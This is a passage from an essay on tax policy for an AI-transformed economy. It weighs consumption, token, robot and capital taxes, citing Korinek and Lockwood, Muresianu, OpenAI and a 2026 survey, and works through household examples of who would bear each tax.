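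Muresianu criticizes Korinek and Lockwood for supporting taxes on tokens, robots and digital services. He doesn't mention that they would exempt business use in the first stage and tax robots only in the second. They and Muresianu mostly agree on what to do next, even though they expect very different things from AI. A consumption tax is a fairly safe choice given that disagreement, because the case for it doesn't depend on how many jobs AI replaces. OpenAI's list includes no consumption tax, unless its tax on automated labor turns out to be a charge on the AI services that consumers buy.

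### Who would pay a consumption tax

Critics of consumption taxes usually object that they fall harder on poorer households, which spend a larger share of their income. Suppose one household earns $40,000 and spends all of it, while another earns $400,000 and spends half. A 10 percent tax on spending costs the first household $4,000, or 10 percent of its income, and the second $20,000, or 5 percent.

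Korinek and Lockwood reply that a tax should be judged as part of the whole system of taxes and benefits. Suppose one household owes $4,000 in tax and another owes $20,000. If the government sent each of them $4,000, the first would break even and the second would pay a net $16,000. But the payments would use up a third of the revenue. They would use up more in a real population, which has many more households like the first, and that money couldn't also pay for Social Security.

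Their other answer is to make the tax progressive. Each household would report its income, subtract what it saved and pay rising rates on the rest. The household earning $400,000 would owe tax on $200,000. Borrowing counts as negative saving, so the tax would also reach the founder in the earlier example who lives on loans against her shares. Unlike a value-added tax, it would need reliable records of everyone's saving and borrowing.

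People who have already retired would lose from either version. Many paid income tax on their wages, saved what was left and would pay tax again when they spent it. Social Security's yearly adjustment for prices would protect part of their income, but the higher benefits would use up some of the new revenue.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare how much these taxes would reduce inequality if the government divided the revenue equally among everyone. Consumption taxes help, but less than taxes on capital, because they also fall on people who live on wages. Token taxes can help at first, but their effect fades. The survey argues that as AI software becomes abundant, the income goes to the owners of the chips and robots that run it.

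That ranking supports OpenAI's preference for taxing capital rather than the order that Korinek and Lockwood propose. But the survey measures only how income is divided. By design, it leaves out how people would change their saving in response to a tax, and the case against taxing capital rests mainly on that response.
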